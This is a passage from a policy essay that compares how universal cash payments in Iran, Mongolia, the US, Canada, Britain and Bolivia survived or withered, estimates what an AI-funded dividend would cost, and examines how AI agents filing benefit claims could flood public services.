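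Governments also tried to pay fewer people, and mostly failed. In 2016 parliament passed a law that would have removed about 24 million people from the payment. The government, facing an election the next year, removed about 5 million and had to put 1.5 million of them back after they complained. In 2018 it dropped a plan to remove millions more after unrest in about a hundred cities. The Iran Primer describes how the larger payments of 2022, meant for the poorest households, went to most of the population because the government feared a backlash.

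In April 2025 the labor minister announced a plan to drop about 18 million of the nearly 80 million recipients (Baghishov, *Iran plans to pull plug on cash subsidy payments for most citizens*, 2025). Sinaiee (*As economy struggles, Pezeshkian eyes reining in cash handouts*, 2025) blamed the failure of earlier attempts on the lack of a transparent tax database. This time the government did cut the list, but only briefly. In January 2026, after a week of protests, it announced the food credit (Arab News, *Iranians to receive monthly payment amid economic woes, protests*, 2026). The credit covered mainly the people who had been getting cash before the cuts (Financial Tribune, *Iran Rolls Out Support Plan With Nationwide Food Voucher Credit*).

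The government apparently funded the credit by ending a cheap exchange rate for food importers, so food prices were likely to rise just as people received help to pay them. The broadcaster DW reported that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast inflation of nearly 69% for 2026. At that rate, an unchanged credit would lose about 40% of its value in a year. In October 2026 Asgari (2026), on the Iranian news site Kiyan Online, mocked an increase of 5 million rials as less than the price of one chicken. Later that month the government said it was preparing a larger voucher, according to Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026).

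Inflation only partly explains why Iran's payment withered, since governments could have raised it sooner. The World Bank's *Poverty & Equity Brief* (2024) found that poverty in Iran fell from 29.3% to 21.9% between 2020 and 2022, and attributed the fall partly to increases in the cash payments, along with rising earnings. Karshenas and Tabatabai think the government deliberately let the payment wither because ending it was politically impossible. The economist Salehi-Isfahani concluded in *Iran’s Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* that such payments must fund themselves and not depend on the general budget.

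Karshenas and Tabatabai point out that a payment funded by higher energy prices loses its source of money if those prices lead people to use less energy. A tax on companies' use of AI would have the same weakness if firms avoided it by using less AI or buying it abroad.

### Mongolia's mining money

Mongolia's payments began as election promises. In 2004 one of the two main parties promised 10,000 tugrik a month for every child, and the other promised 500,000 to newlyweds and the parents of newborns. The two parties then governed together and could afford 3,000 a month per child, at first only for poor families with three or more children. In 2008 one party promised every citizen 1 million tugrik and the other promised 1.5 million. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments* notes that nobody knew whether these would be single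 or regular payments.

The financial crisis delayed fulfillment of the promises, but voters remembered them. In 2010 the government set up a Human Development Fund to collect mining revenue and used it to pay every citizen 21,000 tugrik a month, roughly $16 at the time. Some of the money was an advance from mining companies on future royalties, according to Development Pathways, a social policy consultancy. The government went ahead despite an agreement with the IMF. In 2012 the fund spent as much as 18% of all government revenue, about twice what it collected from the mines.

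Mongolia's economy was growing by almost 14% a year during this period. The payments failed because the government had set them to match what the parties had promised and had no savings to draw on when growth slowed, not because the country was poor or its mines were exhausted. After the 2012 election, the government stopped paying every citizen and went back to paying only for children, at 20,000 tugrik a month. The fund's debts of more than 1 trillion tugrik passed to the savings fund that replaced it, which could not start saving until 2019.

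The child payment has done much better. By 2014 it reached about 994,000 children, over 99% of those under 18, and cost 1.5% of national income. According to Devpolicy Blog's *Resources to cash* (2015), the government also announced that it would stop tying the payment to mining revenue. In 2017 Mongolia agreed to limit the payment to the poorest children in return for another IMF loan. Two years later it was paying for every child again, and in the pandemic it raised the payment fivefold, to 100,000 tugrik (about $35) a month, according to UNICEF's *Child money for every child*.

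Mongolia also gave people shares, which some advocates of AI dividends think are harder to take away than cash. In 2011 every citizen received 1,072 shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state coal company. Citizens could sell them only to the government, which bought many back before elections. It paid older people 1 million tugrik for their shares just before the 2012 election, and let anyone sell a third of theirs for 300,426 tugrik before the 2016 election.

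When the company paid a dividend in 2020, only about a third of Mongolians still had all their shares. They got 96,480 tugrik each, or $34. Kelsey Piper had predicted that people would sell a promised share of AI revenue too cheaply, but the Mongolians who sold in 2016 don't seem to have done so. They received about nine times what their shares would have earned in the 2020 dividend, years before anyone knew there would be one. The larger weakness was that the state kept almost 85% of the company and decided how much the company paid out.

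### The American child payments and Canada's carbon rebate

The United States paid parents monthly for only half a year. A March 2021 law raised the child tax credit from $2,000 a year to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones. It also gave the full amount to families who earned too little to get it before. The tax agency paid half the credit in monthly installments of $250 or $300 per child from July to December. The December payment reached more than 61 million children, close to 90% of children in the country.

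On the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts tax credits and benefits, child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, then rose to 12.4% in 2022. Stimulus checks account for part of that swing, so the monthly figures are a better guide to the effect of the child payments. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that child poverty rose from 12.1% in December 2021 to 17% in January 2022, the first month without a payment. That was 3.7 million more children in poverty.

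The child tax credit payments ended because the 2021 law covered a single year and Congress did not extend them. The House passed a bill to continue them for another year, but the Senate was evenly split, so Democrats needed every one of their senators. In December 2021, Joe Manchin of West Virginia announced that he could not support the bill. He objected to its total cost and had wanted a work requirement for parents. A 2025 law raised the credit to $2,200, but families with very low earnings still get less than the full amount.

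Canada's rebate had more time to gain public support. In 2019 the federal government put a charge on fuel in provinces that had no carbon price of their own, and returned about 90% of the proceeds to households there. The rebate had no income test, and rural residents got a supplement. In 2024–25 a family of four received C$1,120 in Ontario and C$1,800 in Alberta. Poorer households tended to receive more than the charge cost them because they burn less fuel.

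The opposition Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax." Mark Carney, who became the Liberal prime minister in March 2025, set the consumer charge to zero by regulation from April 1. Households received their last rebate on April 22, six days before the Liberals won a general election. Neither main party offered to keep the rebate and fund it another way.

One reason may be that many people didn't know about it. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger and colleagues surveyed people in Canada and in Switzerland, which returns part of its carbon levy to every resident. Many did not know they were getting a rebate, and those who did tended to underestimate it. Canada paid its rebate through the annual tax return for the first three years, then switched to deposits every three months in 2022. Swiss residents still get theirs as a deduction from their health insurance bills, recently about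 60 francs a year.

The researchers then told some respondents how much they actually received. Support for the carbon tax rose slightly in Switzerland, but in Canada it may even have fallen, especially among Conservative voters. People's opinions of the rebate depended largely on which party they supported. This is evidence against the idea that a government can save an unpopular tax by publicizing the rebate, although one survey experiment can't show how years of clearly labeled payments would affect support.

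### Britain's winter fuel payment

Britain introduced a winter fuel payment for pensioners in 1997. A household usually got £200, or £300 if it included someone aged 80 or over, and nearly all payments were automatic. In July 2024 Rachel Reeves, the new Labour finance minister, limited the payment in England and Wales to pensioners on Pension Credit or another means-tested benefit. About 10 million people lost it. Reeves expected to save around £1.4 billion that year.

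In theory, limiting the UK's winter fuel payment to pensioners on Pension Credit took money only from people who didn't need it. But about a third of households entitled to Pension Credit don't claim it, and they lost the winter fuel payment too. Pensioners whose income was a few pounds too high for Pension Credit also lost the whole £200 or £300.

The House of Commons upheld the winter fuel cut by 348 votes to 228 in September 2024. Labour then did badly in the local elections of May 2025, and many Labour politicians blamed the cut. In June Reeves restored the payment to every pensioner with an income of £35,000 or less, about 9 million people in England and Wales. The government now also pays richer pensioners, unless they opt out, and takes the money back through the tax system. This still saves about £450 million a year compared with letting everybody keep the money.

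Inflation had cost these pensioners far more without any comparable revolt. The basic payment has been £200 since 2000, and by 2025 it had lost nearly half its buying power. Reeves provoked fury by taking away in one year a payment that her predecessors had let inflation erode over a quarter of a century.

### Payments that have lasted

Bolivia has paid a pension to nearly all its older people since 2008 through Renta Dignidad, or "dignity pension." Everyone aged 60 or over qualifies, and people who already have another pension get a smaller amount. The money comes from state companies and a tax on oil and gas. The payment started at 200 bolivianos a month, and the government had raised it to 350 by 2019. It survived a fall in gas revenue after 2014 and the ousting in 2019 of Evo Morales, the president who introduced it.

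It had a less successful predecessor. In 1997 Bolivia began paying people aged 65 and over $248 a year out of the public's shares in partly privatized companies. Sanders proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies. A new government suspended the payment the next year, after a single round, and later replaced it with one of about $60. Another government restored the larger sum in 2003. The payment was suspended once while the public owned the shares that funded it, but has continued since it began to depend mostly on taxes.

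The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, started paying every resident citizen about $200 every three months in November 2025. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States helped build, partly to compensate for its nuclear tests there. Paying 40,000 people $800 a year would cost $32 million, about 2.5% of the fund's $1.3 billion. That is a cautious share, and Mongolia's politicians had nothing comparable. But the program is only a year old and hasn't been through a market crash or a change of government.

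Alberta intended its payment to be temporary. In January 2006 the Canadian province sent C$400 to almost every resident because high oil and gas prices had given it a surplus. The checks cost about C$1.4 billion and became known as "Ralph bucks," after the premier, Ralph Klein. They do not seem to have won him much support. Two months later only 55% of his party's delegates backed him in a leadership vote, and he left office that year.

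| Payment | Who received it | Where the money came from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, cash | Nearly everyone | Higher fuel prices and borrowing | Still running, but inflation destroyed most of its value |
| Mongolia, all citizens | Everyone | Mining revenue and debt | Ended in 2012 |
| Mongolia, children | Every child | Mining, then the general budget | Survived an attempt to narrow it |
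| United States, monthly child payments | Nearly 90% of children | The general budget | Lapsed after six months |
| Canada, carbon rebate | Households in provinces under the federal charge | The carbon charge | Ended in 2025 with the charge |
| Switzerland, carbon rebate | Every resident | The carbon levy | Running since 2010 |
| Britain, winter fuel | Nearly all pensioners | The general budget | Narrowed in 2024, largely restored in 2025 |
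| Bolivia, older people | Everyone aged 60 or over | Oil and gas taxes, state companies | Running since 2008 |
| Marshall Islands | Every resident citizen | A trust fund | Began in November 2025 |
| Alberta | Nearly every resident | An oil and gas surplus | Paid once, in 2006 |

### Whether paying everyone wins more defenders

Many supporters of universal payments believe that a program only for the poor will always be underfunded. In 1998 the sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme made the best-known case for this idea, arguing that countries that aim benefits narrowly at the poor redistribute less, because middle-class voters won't support a large budget for something they don't receive.

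Iran and Britain fit the theory well. Iranian governments spent years trying to take the payment away from richer people and repeatedly backed down, and Britain's Labour government gave way within a year. Mongolia's child payment covered every child again soon after the IMF insisted on narrowing it.

Wide coverage did not guarantee that a payment lasted. The American child payments went to almost nine children in ten, and Canada's rebate went to practically every household in the provinces that had it, yet few voters fought to keep either. Mongolia's payment to all citizens ended, while its payment for children survived. American food aid, which only poor households get, has lasted since 1964. Congress has tightened its rules, as it did in 2025, but the amount rises with food prices each year, so inflation has not eroded it as it did Iran's payment.

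The theory is also vague about what a program's defenders will protect. Iran's recipients stopped governments from removing people from the list but did not stop the money from losing its value. People are easier to organize against a sudden cut that affects some of them than against a gradual loss that affects everyone. If that's right, a universal payment is much better protected against cuts to eligibility than against inflation.

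Who receives a payment may matter more to whether it lasts than how many people do. Britain's pensioners and Bolivia's older people vote in large numbers and qualify for life. American parents had half a year to get used to a payment that was temporary by law. An AI dividend for everyone would include older people, who are good at defending benefits, while displacement insurance would go to people who hope to stop needing it.

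### Whether it helps to know where the money comes from

The second theory is that people defend a payment when they can see who pays it and why they are owed it. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler has shown that many Americans who benefit from tax breaks and other hidden programs say they have never used a government program. They are unlikely to object when a politician proposes cutting those benefits. Sanders's and Talarico's plans both rely on people seeing why they are owed the money, since the plans would present it as the public's own return on AI.

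Canada seems to support this theory, because many recipients hardly noticed the rebate, but Switzerland contradicts it. Few Swiss people know about their rebate, yet they have received it every year since 2010, including after voters rejected a tougher climate law in 2021. A payment that few people notice is hard to defend, but people also have little reason to attack it.

Iranians knew why they were getting cash because they paid more for gasoline every time they filled a tank. Mongolians knew their payments came from the mines because politicians had told them so in two election campaigns. Neither payment kept its value. In Canada, the clear link to the source may even have done harm. The rebate existed only because of the carbon charge, so when voters turned against the charge, the rebate ended too.

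If a single tax on AI companies paid for everyone's check, a campaign against the tax would also threaten the check, and the companies would have more money to campaign with than any group of Canadian drivers did. A payment funded from general taxation would have no single opponent like this, but it would have to compete with hospitals and schools for money every year.

Several of the cases fit a simpler rule better than they fit either theory. The rule is that a payment's fate depends on what happens to it if politicians do nothing. The American payments expired automatically, and keeping them would have taken the votes of 50 senators. Iran's payment lost value without anyone cutting it. The Swiss rebate and Bolivia's pension continue unless somebody changes the law. But the rule fails in Canada and Britain, where governments did act, so it is at most part of the explanation.

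These comparisons are only suggestive, because they cover just ten payments in eight countries. Suppose survival depends on only five yes-or-no factors: whether everyone qualifies, whether people know the source of the money, whether that source is steady, whether the payment rises with prices, and whether it continues without a new vote. Those factors can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations have no example. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to design. Iran had sanctions and war, and the American payments needed the vote of one particular senator.

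The ten payments are not a fair sample either. They are famous because something dramatic happened to them or because advocates like to cite them. Case studies rarely cover small payments that a ministry quietly dropped, or uneventful ones that have gone out every month for fifty years. A proper test would list every payment that governments launched in some period and track which were still paying, how many people they reached and what the money could buy.

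## Whether lessons from small payments hold for large ones

Most of the payments compared so far were too small to live on. Alaska paid $1,000 for the whole of 2025, and a British pensioner household usually gets £200 a winter. Iran's payments came closer to a living income, but they dwindled, partly because their funding never covered their cost. People who lose their wages to AI would need a payment that covers rent and food every month.

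### The cost of $1,000 a month

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 10% of GDP. That equals 44% of federal spending in the 2026 fiscal year, which was an estimated $7.4 trillion, or 22.9% of GDP, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). The deficit that year was $1.99 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Borrowing the whole cost of the payments would raise it to $5.2 trillion.

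Even $1,000 a month would not replace most people's wages. Nadine earned $3,400 a month at the call center. Paying every adult $3,400 a month would cost $11 trillion a year, or about a third of GDP, before counting what the government would recover in taxes.

Displacement insurance looks much cheaper. Goldman expects AI to displace up to 9% of workers, about 15 million people. If all of them were out of work at once and the government paid each one Nadine's full old wage, the bill would be about $620 billion a year, a fifth of the cost of $1,000 for everyone. The insurance stays much cheaper only while most people still have jobs.

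A public fund, rather than taxes, could provide the $1,000 a month. If it paid out 4% a year, it would need $300,000 for each adult, or $81 trillion in total. That is two and a half times GDP and nearly 12 times what Sanders's fund would hold. Alaska's fund, after almost 50 years of oil money, holds $124,000 per resident. A fund that paid out a larger share each year could be smaller, but it would shrink if it paid out more than it earned after inflation.

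Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, propose that governments help households build their own savings. Someone who saved $200 a month from age 25, earning 5% a year after inflation, would have about $300,000 at 65. This would do little for a person who loses her career at 35, and the paper presents the idea as an addition to welfare payments and retraining.

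### What AI might add

American companies' yearly profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by another $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Even if AI had caused the entire rise and the government had taken all of it, the money would have covered less than a fifth of the $3.2 trillion.

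Growth over a decade could bring in more. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues cite forecasts that AI will add 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points to yearly growth in output per worker. The table adds those figures to the 1.8% yearly growth forecast in the Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026) and assumes that people work as much as they do now.

| AI adds to yearly growth | Extra output in the tenth year, in 2026 dollars | Share of it that would fund $1,000 a month |
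|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $0.4 trillion | All of it would cover about an eighth of the cost |
| 1.0 point | $4.0 trillion | 82% |
| 2.5 points | $10.6 trillion | 31% |

The federal government now collects 16.7% of GDP, so even in the best case it would have to take nearly twice its usual share of the new output. The assumption about hours is also optimistic, because a country where AI has pushed many people out of work would produce less than the table implies.

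In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) asked how productive AI must become to pay for a transfer of 11% of GDP, close to the $1,000 a month here. He used a standard model of automation in which the set of tasks machines can do stays fixed. If the government captures about 15% of the income from AI, machines would have to become 5 to 7 times as productive at those tasks as automation is today. If it captures 33%, about 3.2 times is enough. Under the same formula, full nationalization would lower the figure only to about 1.5, or not as far if state ownership raised running costs. Replacing Nadine's wage for everyone would require roughly 12 times today's productivity at 15% capture, or 7 times at 33%.

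Nayebi also found that opening AI markets to competition can raise the threshold, because lower prices leave less profit to tax. He treats this as a fiscal result and doesn't recommend monopoly. Customers would gain from the lower prices, but people without an income would still need money to live on.

Some forecasters imagine far larger payments. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China slow AI down and sell permits to build computing power and robots. The US government would give most of the fees to adults as a dividend, which would start at $45,000 a person in 2032 and reach $1 million by 2035, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would still have jobs, Rodriguez and Cox report in a summary of a podcast on the plan. Paying $1 million to each of 270 million adults would take more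 than eight times today's GDP. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and no legislature could prudently promise such sums in advance. Mongolia's parties made similar promises with money from mines.

### An equal payment depends on the tax behind it

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that an equal payment by itself does not change the variance of incomes, a measure of how far they spread around the average. If one person lives on $20,000 a year and another on $180,000, giving each of them $12,000 leaves the gap at $160,000.

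Relative measures of inequality do fall. The richer person had nine times the poorer person's income and now has six times. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, drops from 0.40 to 0.36. Growiec and colleagues call this kind of effect slight, and for small payments it is. But for a person with no other income, receiving $12,000 matters far more than the change in either statistic.

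How much the gap narrows then depends on how the government raises the $24,000. If it charged each person $12,000, nothing would change. A 12% tax on both incomes would cut the gap to $140,800. A 24% tax on $100,000 of investment income that only the richer person has would cut it to $136,000.

### Which taxes would last

Most federal revenue now depends on wages. In the first eight months of the 2026 fiscal year, income and payroll taxes raised $3.1 trillion, including $2.5 trillion that employers and other payers withheld (CBO, *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026*, 2026). Total revenue was $3.7 trillion (American Action Forum, *Debt and Deficit (Lack of) Progress Report*, 2026). Withholding therefore supplied about two-thirds of revenue, and a 10% fall in it would cost the government roughly $375 billion a year.

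Growiec and colleagues compare the alternatives in a model with three inputs: human thinking, AI software and physical capital, which includes computers and robots. Once AI can do every valuable task better than people, software is abundant because companies can copy it onto any machine. Machines are then the scarce input, and nearly all income goes to their owners.

If the price of AI services falls, a tax on AI use would raise less and less money. Such a tax is often called a token tax because it charges for each small piece of text a model processes. It could work well at first, since a few companies own the leading models. A tax on income from machines would keep its value, as would permits or shared ownership. But if one company kept a monopoly on the best model and charged high prices, a token tax could keep raising money for years. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave market power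 out of their model.

The lasting sources have problems too. Owners can move machines and profits abroad, so a high tax on capital would probably need agreement between countries. Permits would be harder to evade because governments would sell them before anyone built the machines. Land can't move, but all natural resources together earn less than 5% of income, so a 100% tax would raise at most $1.6 trillion, half the cost of paying $1,000 a month. Consumption taxes are steadier in a downturn. They fall heavily on people who spend everything they have, though an equal payment would give most of those people more than they paid in tax.

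### Setting the amount

A legislature could fix the payment in dollars, or tie it to prices, national output or the returns of a fund. Suppose Nadine lives on $1,000 a month and spends $500 on rent, $300 on food and goods, and $200 on services such as tutoring and legal advice. Over ten years AI doubles national output in dollars. Services get 40% cheaper, goods cost 10% more, and rents rise by 80% because AI doesn't create land where people want to live. Her usual purchases now cost $1,350 a month.

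The official price index follows the average household, which in this example spends 30% on rent, 40% on goods and 30% on services. That index rises by only 16%. Finally, suppose the fund triples in value by the eighth year and then loses half its value in a crash.

| Rule | Monthly payment after ten years | What it buys Nadine, compared with today | Cost as a share of output (10% today) | Who bears the risk |
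|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in dollars | $1,000 | 74% | 5% | Recipients bear all inflation |
| Tied to average prices | $1,160 | 86% | 5.8% | Taxpayers bear general inflation, recipients bear their own rents |
| Tied to output | $2,000 | 148% | 10% | Recipients share booms and recessions |
| Tied to fund returns | $1,500, down from $3,000 | 111% | 7.5% | Recipients bear market crashes |

Tying the payment to prices is the usual protection against the kind of loss Iranians suffered, but it does not protect Nadine, because she mostly buys things that did not get cheaper. A separate price index for people who live on the payment would fix much of this, but she would still fall behind everyone whose income rises with output.

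Whether a payment is tied to prices or to output matters less in ordinary times. With CBO's 1.8% growth and 2% inflation, a payment tied to prices would reach about $1,220 after ten years and one tied to output about $1,450. That gap is about $230 a month, compared with $840 in the AI example. Output in dollars grew at a yearly rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026. Ten years at that pace would raise it by 83%, so it is not far-fetched to assume that output doubles, though one quarter is weak evidence.

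A payment tied to output would fall in a recession, when other income falls too. A legislature could guarantee a minimum that rises with prices and add a share of output on top, but the government would then have to borrow in bad years to pay the minimum. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than their own income. That is a reason for legislators to settle the rule before those owners become much richer.

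### When nobody needs the recipients' work

Saffron Huang fears that people who live on a payment would lose their leverage over the government. *Position* (2026), a paper that supports a token tax, uses the same concern to argue for passing the tax early. It compares a country funded by AI taxes with states such as Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, which are funded by oil and have little reason to look after their people.

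The comparison with Saudi Arabia is loose because it is a high-income country that spends heavily on its citizens, which makes it a better example of people with little power than of people in poverty. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) shares the concern about workers who own little capital, but gives Norway as a counterexample, a democracy that puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, which suggests that it matters whether such institutions exist before the wealth arrives.

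The best reply to the worry is in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), which points out that rich countries have kept making large transfers to people whose work the economy doesn't value highly, especially the elderly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people would still be able to vote and to regulate AI. Both points matter, but pensions are an imperfect precedent. Most taxpayers expect to grow old, and many pensioners once paid in, whereas owners of robots would have no similar reason to expect to need the payments themselves. Votes have also protected payments better against being abolished than against being cut, as in Alaska.

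Trammell and Ho sort the plans by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income. Under a universal cash floor, citizens have only their votes. With a public fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Universal basic capital, in which each person owns shares, gives people more control because their dividends don't pass through a government. For the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine equipment that its owners could switch off, much as workers withdraw their labor in a strike. They offer this mainly as an illustration, and note the danger of building shutdown devices into critical machinery.

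Personal ownership helps only if people keep the shares. Growiec and colleagues conclude that inequality would return unless people were prevented from selling or accumulating shares. That rule addresses Piper's example of the stranger with five dollars, but it would also prevent Nadine from selling her shares to pay for nursing school.

### Profits in one country, job losses in another

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) uses a model of the whole economy to show that AI can leave everyone better off. Total output rises, so a tax on the workers who gain from AI can more than compensate the workers it replaces and still leave the first group ahead. This works when one government can tax the winners and pay the losers. When a Manila call center worker loses her job to software, the software's owners may live in California, where the Philippine government can't tax them.

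Growiec and colleagues note that when a country's AI is foreign-owned, inequality among its residents may look lower because the largest incomes have gone abroad, even though the country as a whole is poorer.

One proposal would base companies' payments on where they sell, not where they are registered. A government could then charge a foreign AI company for its sales to local customers. That would help in many places but not much in Manila, because the call center was an export business and the customer who switched to software is probably an American bank. The Philippines could instead buy shares in foreign AI companies through a public fund and collect dividends, but it would need the money for the shares before the jobs disappeared.

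Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend system that would share concentrated AI wealth across countries. At today's values, if Sanders's fund paid its $350 billion a year to all of the world's roughly 8 billion people, each would get only about $43. The same money would do much more good if it went only to the poorest, as GiveDirectly proposes, but American voters would have to give up their own checks. A founding country could also cancel the payments, as the United States did with much of its foreign aid in 2025.

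### Which lessons carry over

Recipient lists, identity checks and appeals matter more as the payment grows. A list that missed 1% of American adults would leave out 2.7 million people, some of whom would have no other income. A thief could collect $12,000 a year for each invented identity. An Alaskan can wait two months for an appeal over a yearly dividend, but a person who lives on the payment could lose her home in that time. The office would therefore have to keep paying during most disputes and accept some losses.

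The evidence on work is a much weaker guide to large payments. OpenResearch's $1,000 a month lowered employment by 4.1 percentage points. If the effect grew in proportion, Nadine's $3,400 would lower it by about 14 points, but neither OpenResearch nor GiveDirectly tested payments of that size. If employment fell that much while employers still needed people, fewer workers would be left to fund the payments. This favors a design like Marinescu's, with a small payment that the government raises as jobs become scarce.

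Small payments are also a poor guide to the politics of large ones. Alaska funds its dividend without an income tax, so residents get a check without a tax bill for it. If payments reached 10% of GDP, millions of people would pay in more than they received and would notice the cost, while millions of recipients would have far more reason to fight for the money than a pensioner has to fight for £200. Nobody knows which group would win. Cash may not settle people's grievances either. *What is Work For?* (2026) examines why benefits and income transfers have not stopped workers displaced by technology from moving toward populist politics, and whether lost status and purpose are part of the reason.

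## AI agents that file claims for people

The effort of claiming keeps many people from getting money they are entitled to, and AI agents can take over much of that work. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own for a user, such as by filling in and sending forms. For example, Nadine could photograph her layoff letter and ask an agent what she can claim. The agent could find the displacement insurance, compare its rules with her payslips, fill in the form, attach the documents and check every few days for a reply.

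AI agents may help most with renewals. Propel, a US company that makes an app for people on food aid, found that about 200,000 of its 5 million monthly users had their payments interrupted, mostly while renewing. Some of them still qualified but lost the money because of paperwork. An agent that keeps track of deadlines would prevent many of these lapses.

AI models also give better advice than they used to. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* describes a test in August and September 2025, in which Propel asked 44 models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get food aid. In 37 states and Washington, DC, savings don't matter for most applicants. Models from early 2024 tended to answer that the person probably didn't qualify, which would have discouraged eligible people from applying. The best models of 2025 answered that it depends on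 the state, and correctly named the 13 states with a savings limit. The test covered only one question, but people who have just lost a job often ask it.

### Evidence of flooding

If claiming gets easier, more claims arrive. Agentic flooding happens when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service, straining it. Schmitz and colleagues published the first broad search for it in August 2026. They count ordinary chatbots as agents because most can now use tools such as web search.

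An AI-assisted search for affected services in 12 countries produced 2,288 candidates. A case qualified only if AI could plausibly have made the service easier to use, demand had visibly changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had blamed AI for the change. Schmitz himself checked each of the 84 cases that passed. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26. Nine of the 84 cases involved benefits.

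In 87% of the cases, people used AI to write a text and then submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet that agents working through government websites on their own were causing surges in requests. Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some letters in those cases ran to more than 4,000 pages.

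The study can't show that AI caused any of these surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. An office with a backlog may also find it easier to blame AI than its own staffing. But the method could just as easily miss cases, because officials who can recognize a chatbot's prose in a long letter can't tell whether AI filled in a box marked "monthly income."

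Reports from Britain in November 2026 fit the same pattern. TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* describes public bodies with growing workloads and no extra budget. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), summarized a Guardian investigation in which an organization of local government lawyers said most complaints were now up to ten times longer. The longest known complaint was about 200 pages. A caseworker for one member of parliament estimated that about half of the office's mail involved some use of AI.

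### Where claims would rise most

Schmitz and colleagues expect the highest risk where a successful claim is worth a lot and difficult paperwork has held demand down, as with tax returns and court claims. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* (2026), for example, Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, describes asking an agent whether the local tax on his house was fair. It told him that his house was in a higher tax band than his neighbors' and offered to take the next steps. He stopped it there, but estimates it could have researched, written and sent an appeal for about 12 pence.

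The earlier example of 1,000 people entitled to a payment shows why the amount matters. About 200 claimed a $200 payment and 800 claimed an $800 one. If agents halve everyone's burden of claiming, those numbers rise to 400 and 1,000. Each program gets 200 more claims, which doubles the number of forms the small program has to process but adds only $40,000 to its bill, compared with $160,000 for the large program.

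The effect on a national budget could be large. Suppose all 15 million workers whom Goldman expects AI to displace were entitled to Nadine's $600 a month. If 60% of them claimed, the payments would cost about $65 billion a year. At 90% take-up they would cost $97 billion, with no fraud or change in the rules. If legislators kept the budget at $65 billion, each monthly payment would have to fall to $400.

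That extra $32 billion would go to people the legislature had promised to pay. But governments often plan to pay fewer people than they promise to. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up. In *Drowning in slop*, the British policy writer Sam Freedman (2026) argues that modern states are built around processes that are hard to use, often deliberately, which helps ration demand.

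Agents may not raise take-up that far. In the Pennsylvania food aid trial, 82% of people offered free help with the application still didn't enroll, mostly because they never called. Someone who doesn't know a payment exists, or doesn't want to deal with the government, may not ask an agent either. The most capable agents also cost money, so better-off claimants may get the best help.

Agents would increase appeals as well as claims, and some of those appeals would succeed. Alaskans appealed about one in eight denials of the 2023 dividend and won 55% of those appeals. If agents had appealed the other denials and won half as often, the state would have paid about 5,600 more people, but it would have had to decide about eight times as many appeals.

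### What governments have done

A government that faces more claims than it budgeted for can spend more, cut the payment, make claiming harder or redesign the service. Cutting a payment usually takes a vote in the legislature. Redesign can take years, because agencies have to share data and often need new laws. An office can make claiming harder in a few days, so Schmitz and colleagues think this could become the default response.

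Official responses have been small so far. Governments reacted explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases, often with little more than guidance on using AI. In 14 cases they added obstacles. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. In 13 cases governments changed the service slightly, and in 21 they introduced their own AI tools, for example to detect fake medical certificates in Brazilian disability claims. Some British bodies now limit the length of complaints or require a fixed template, according to 凤凰网, and Wiltshire's council is considering using AI to summarize long emails.

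AI agents can flood an office with too many requests or with very long ones, such as a 200-page letter, and these need different measures. A fee or a limit of one claim per person reduces the number of requests, and a word limit shortens them. Many countries forbid charging people to apply for welfare, so a benefits office is more likely to require an in-person appointment or an extra interview.

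When an agent does the paperwork, the form no longer deters people like Carl, who don't need the money. Requiring an appointment might still deter them, but Nadine would have to attend too, as would claimants who are ill or live two hours from the office. Los Angeles County already refused a third of food aid applicants because they missed an interview, a step an agent can't complete for them.

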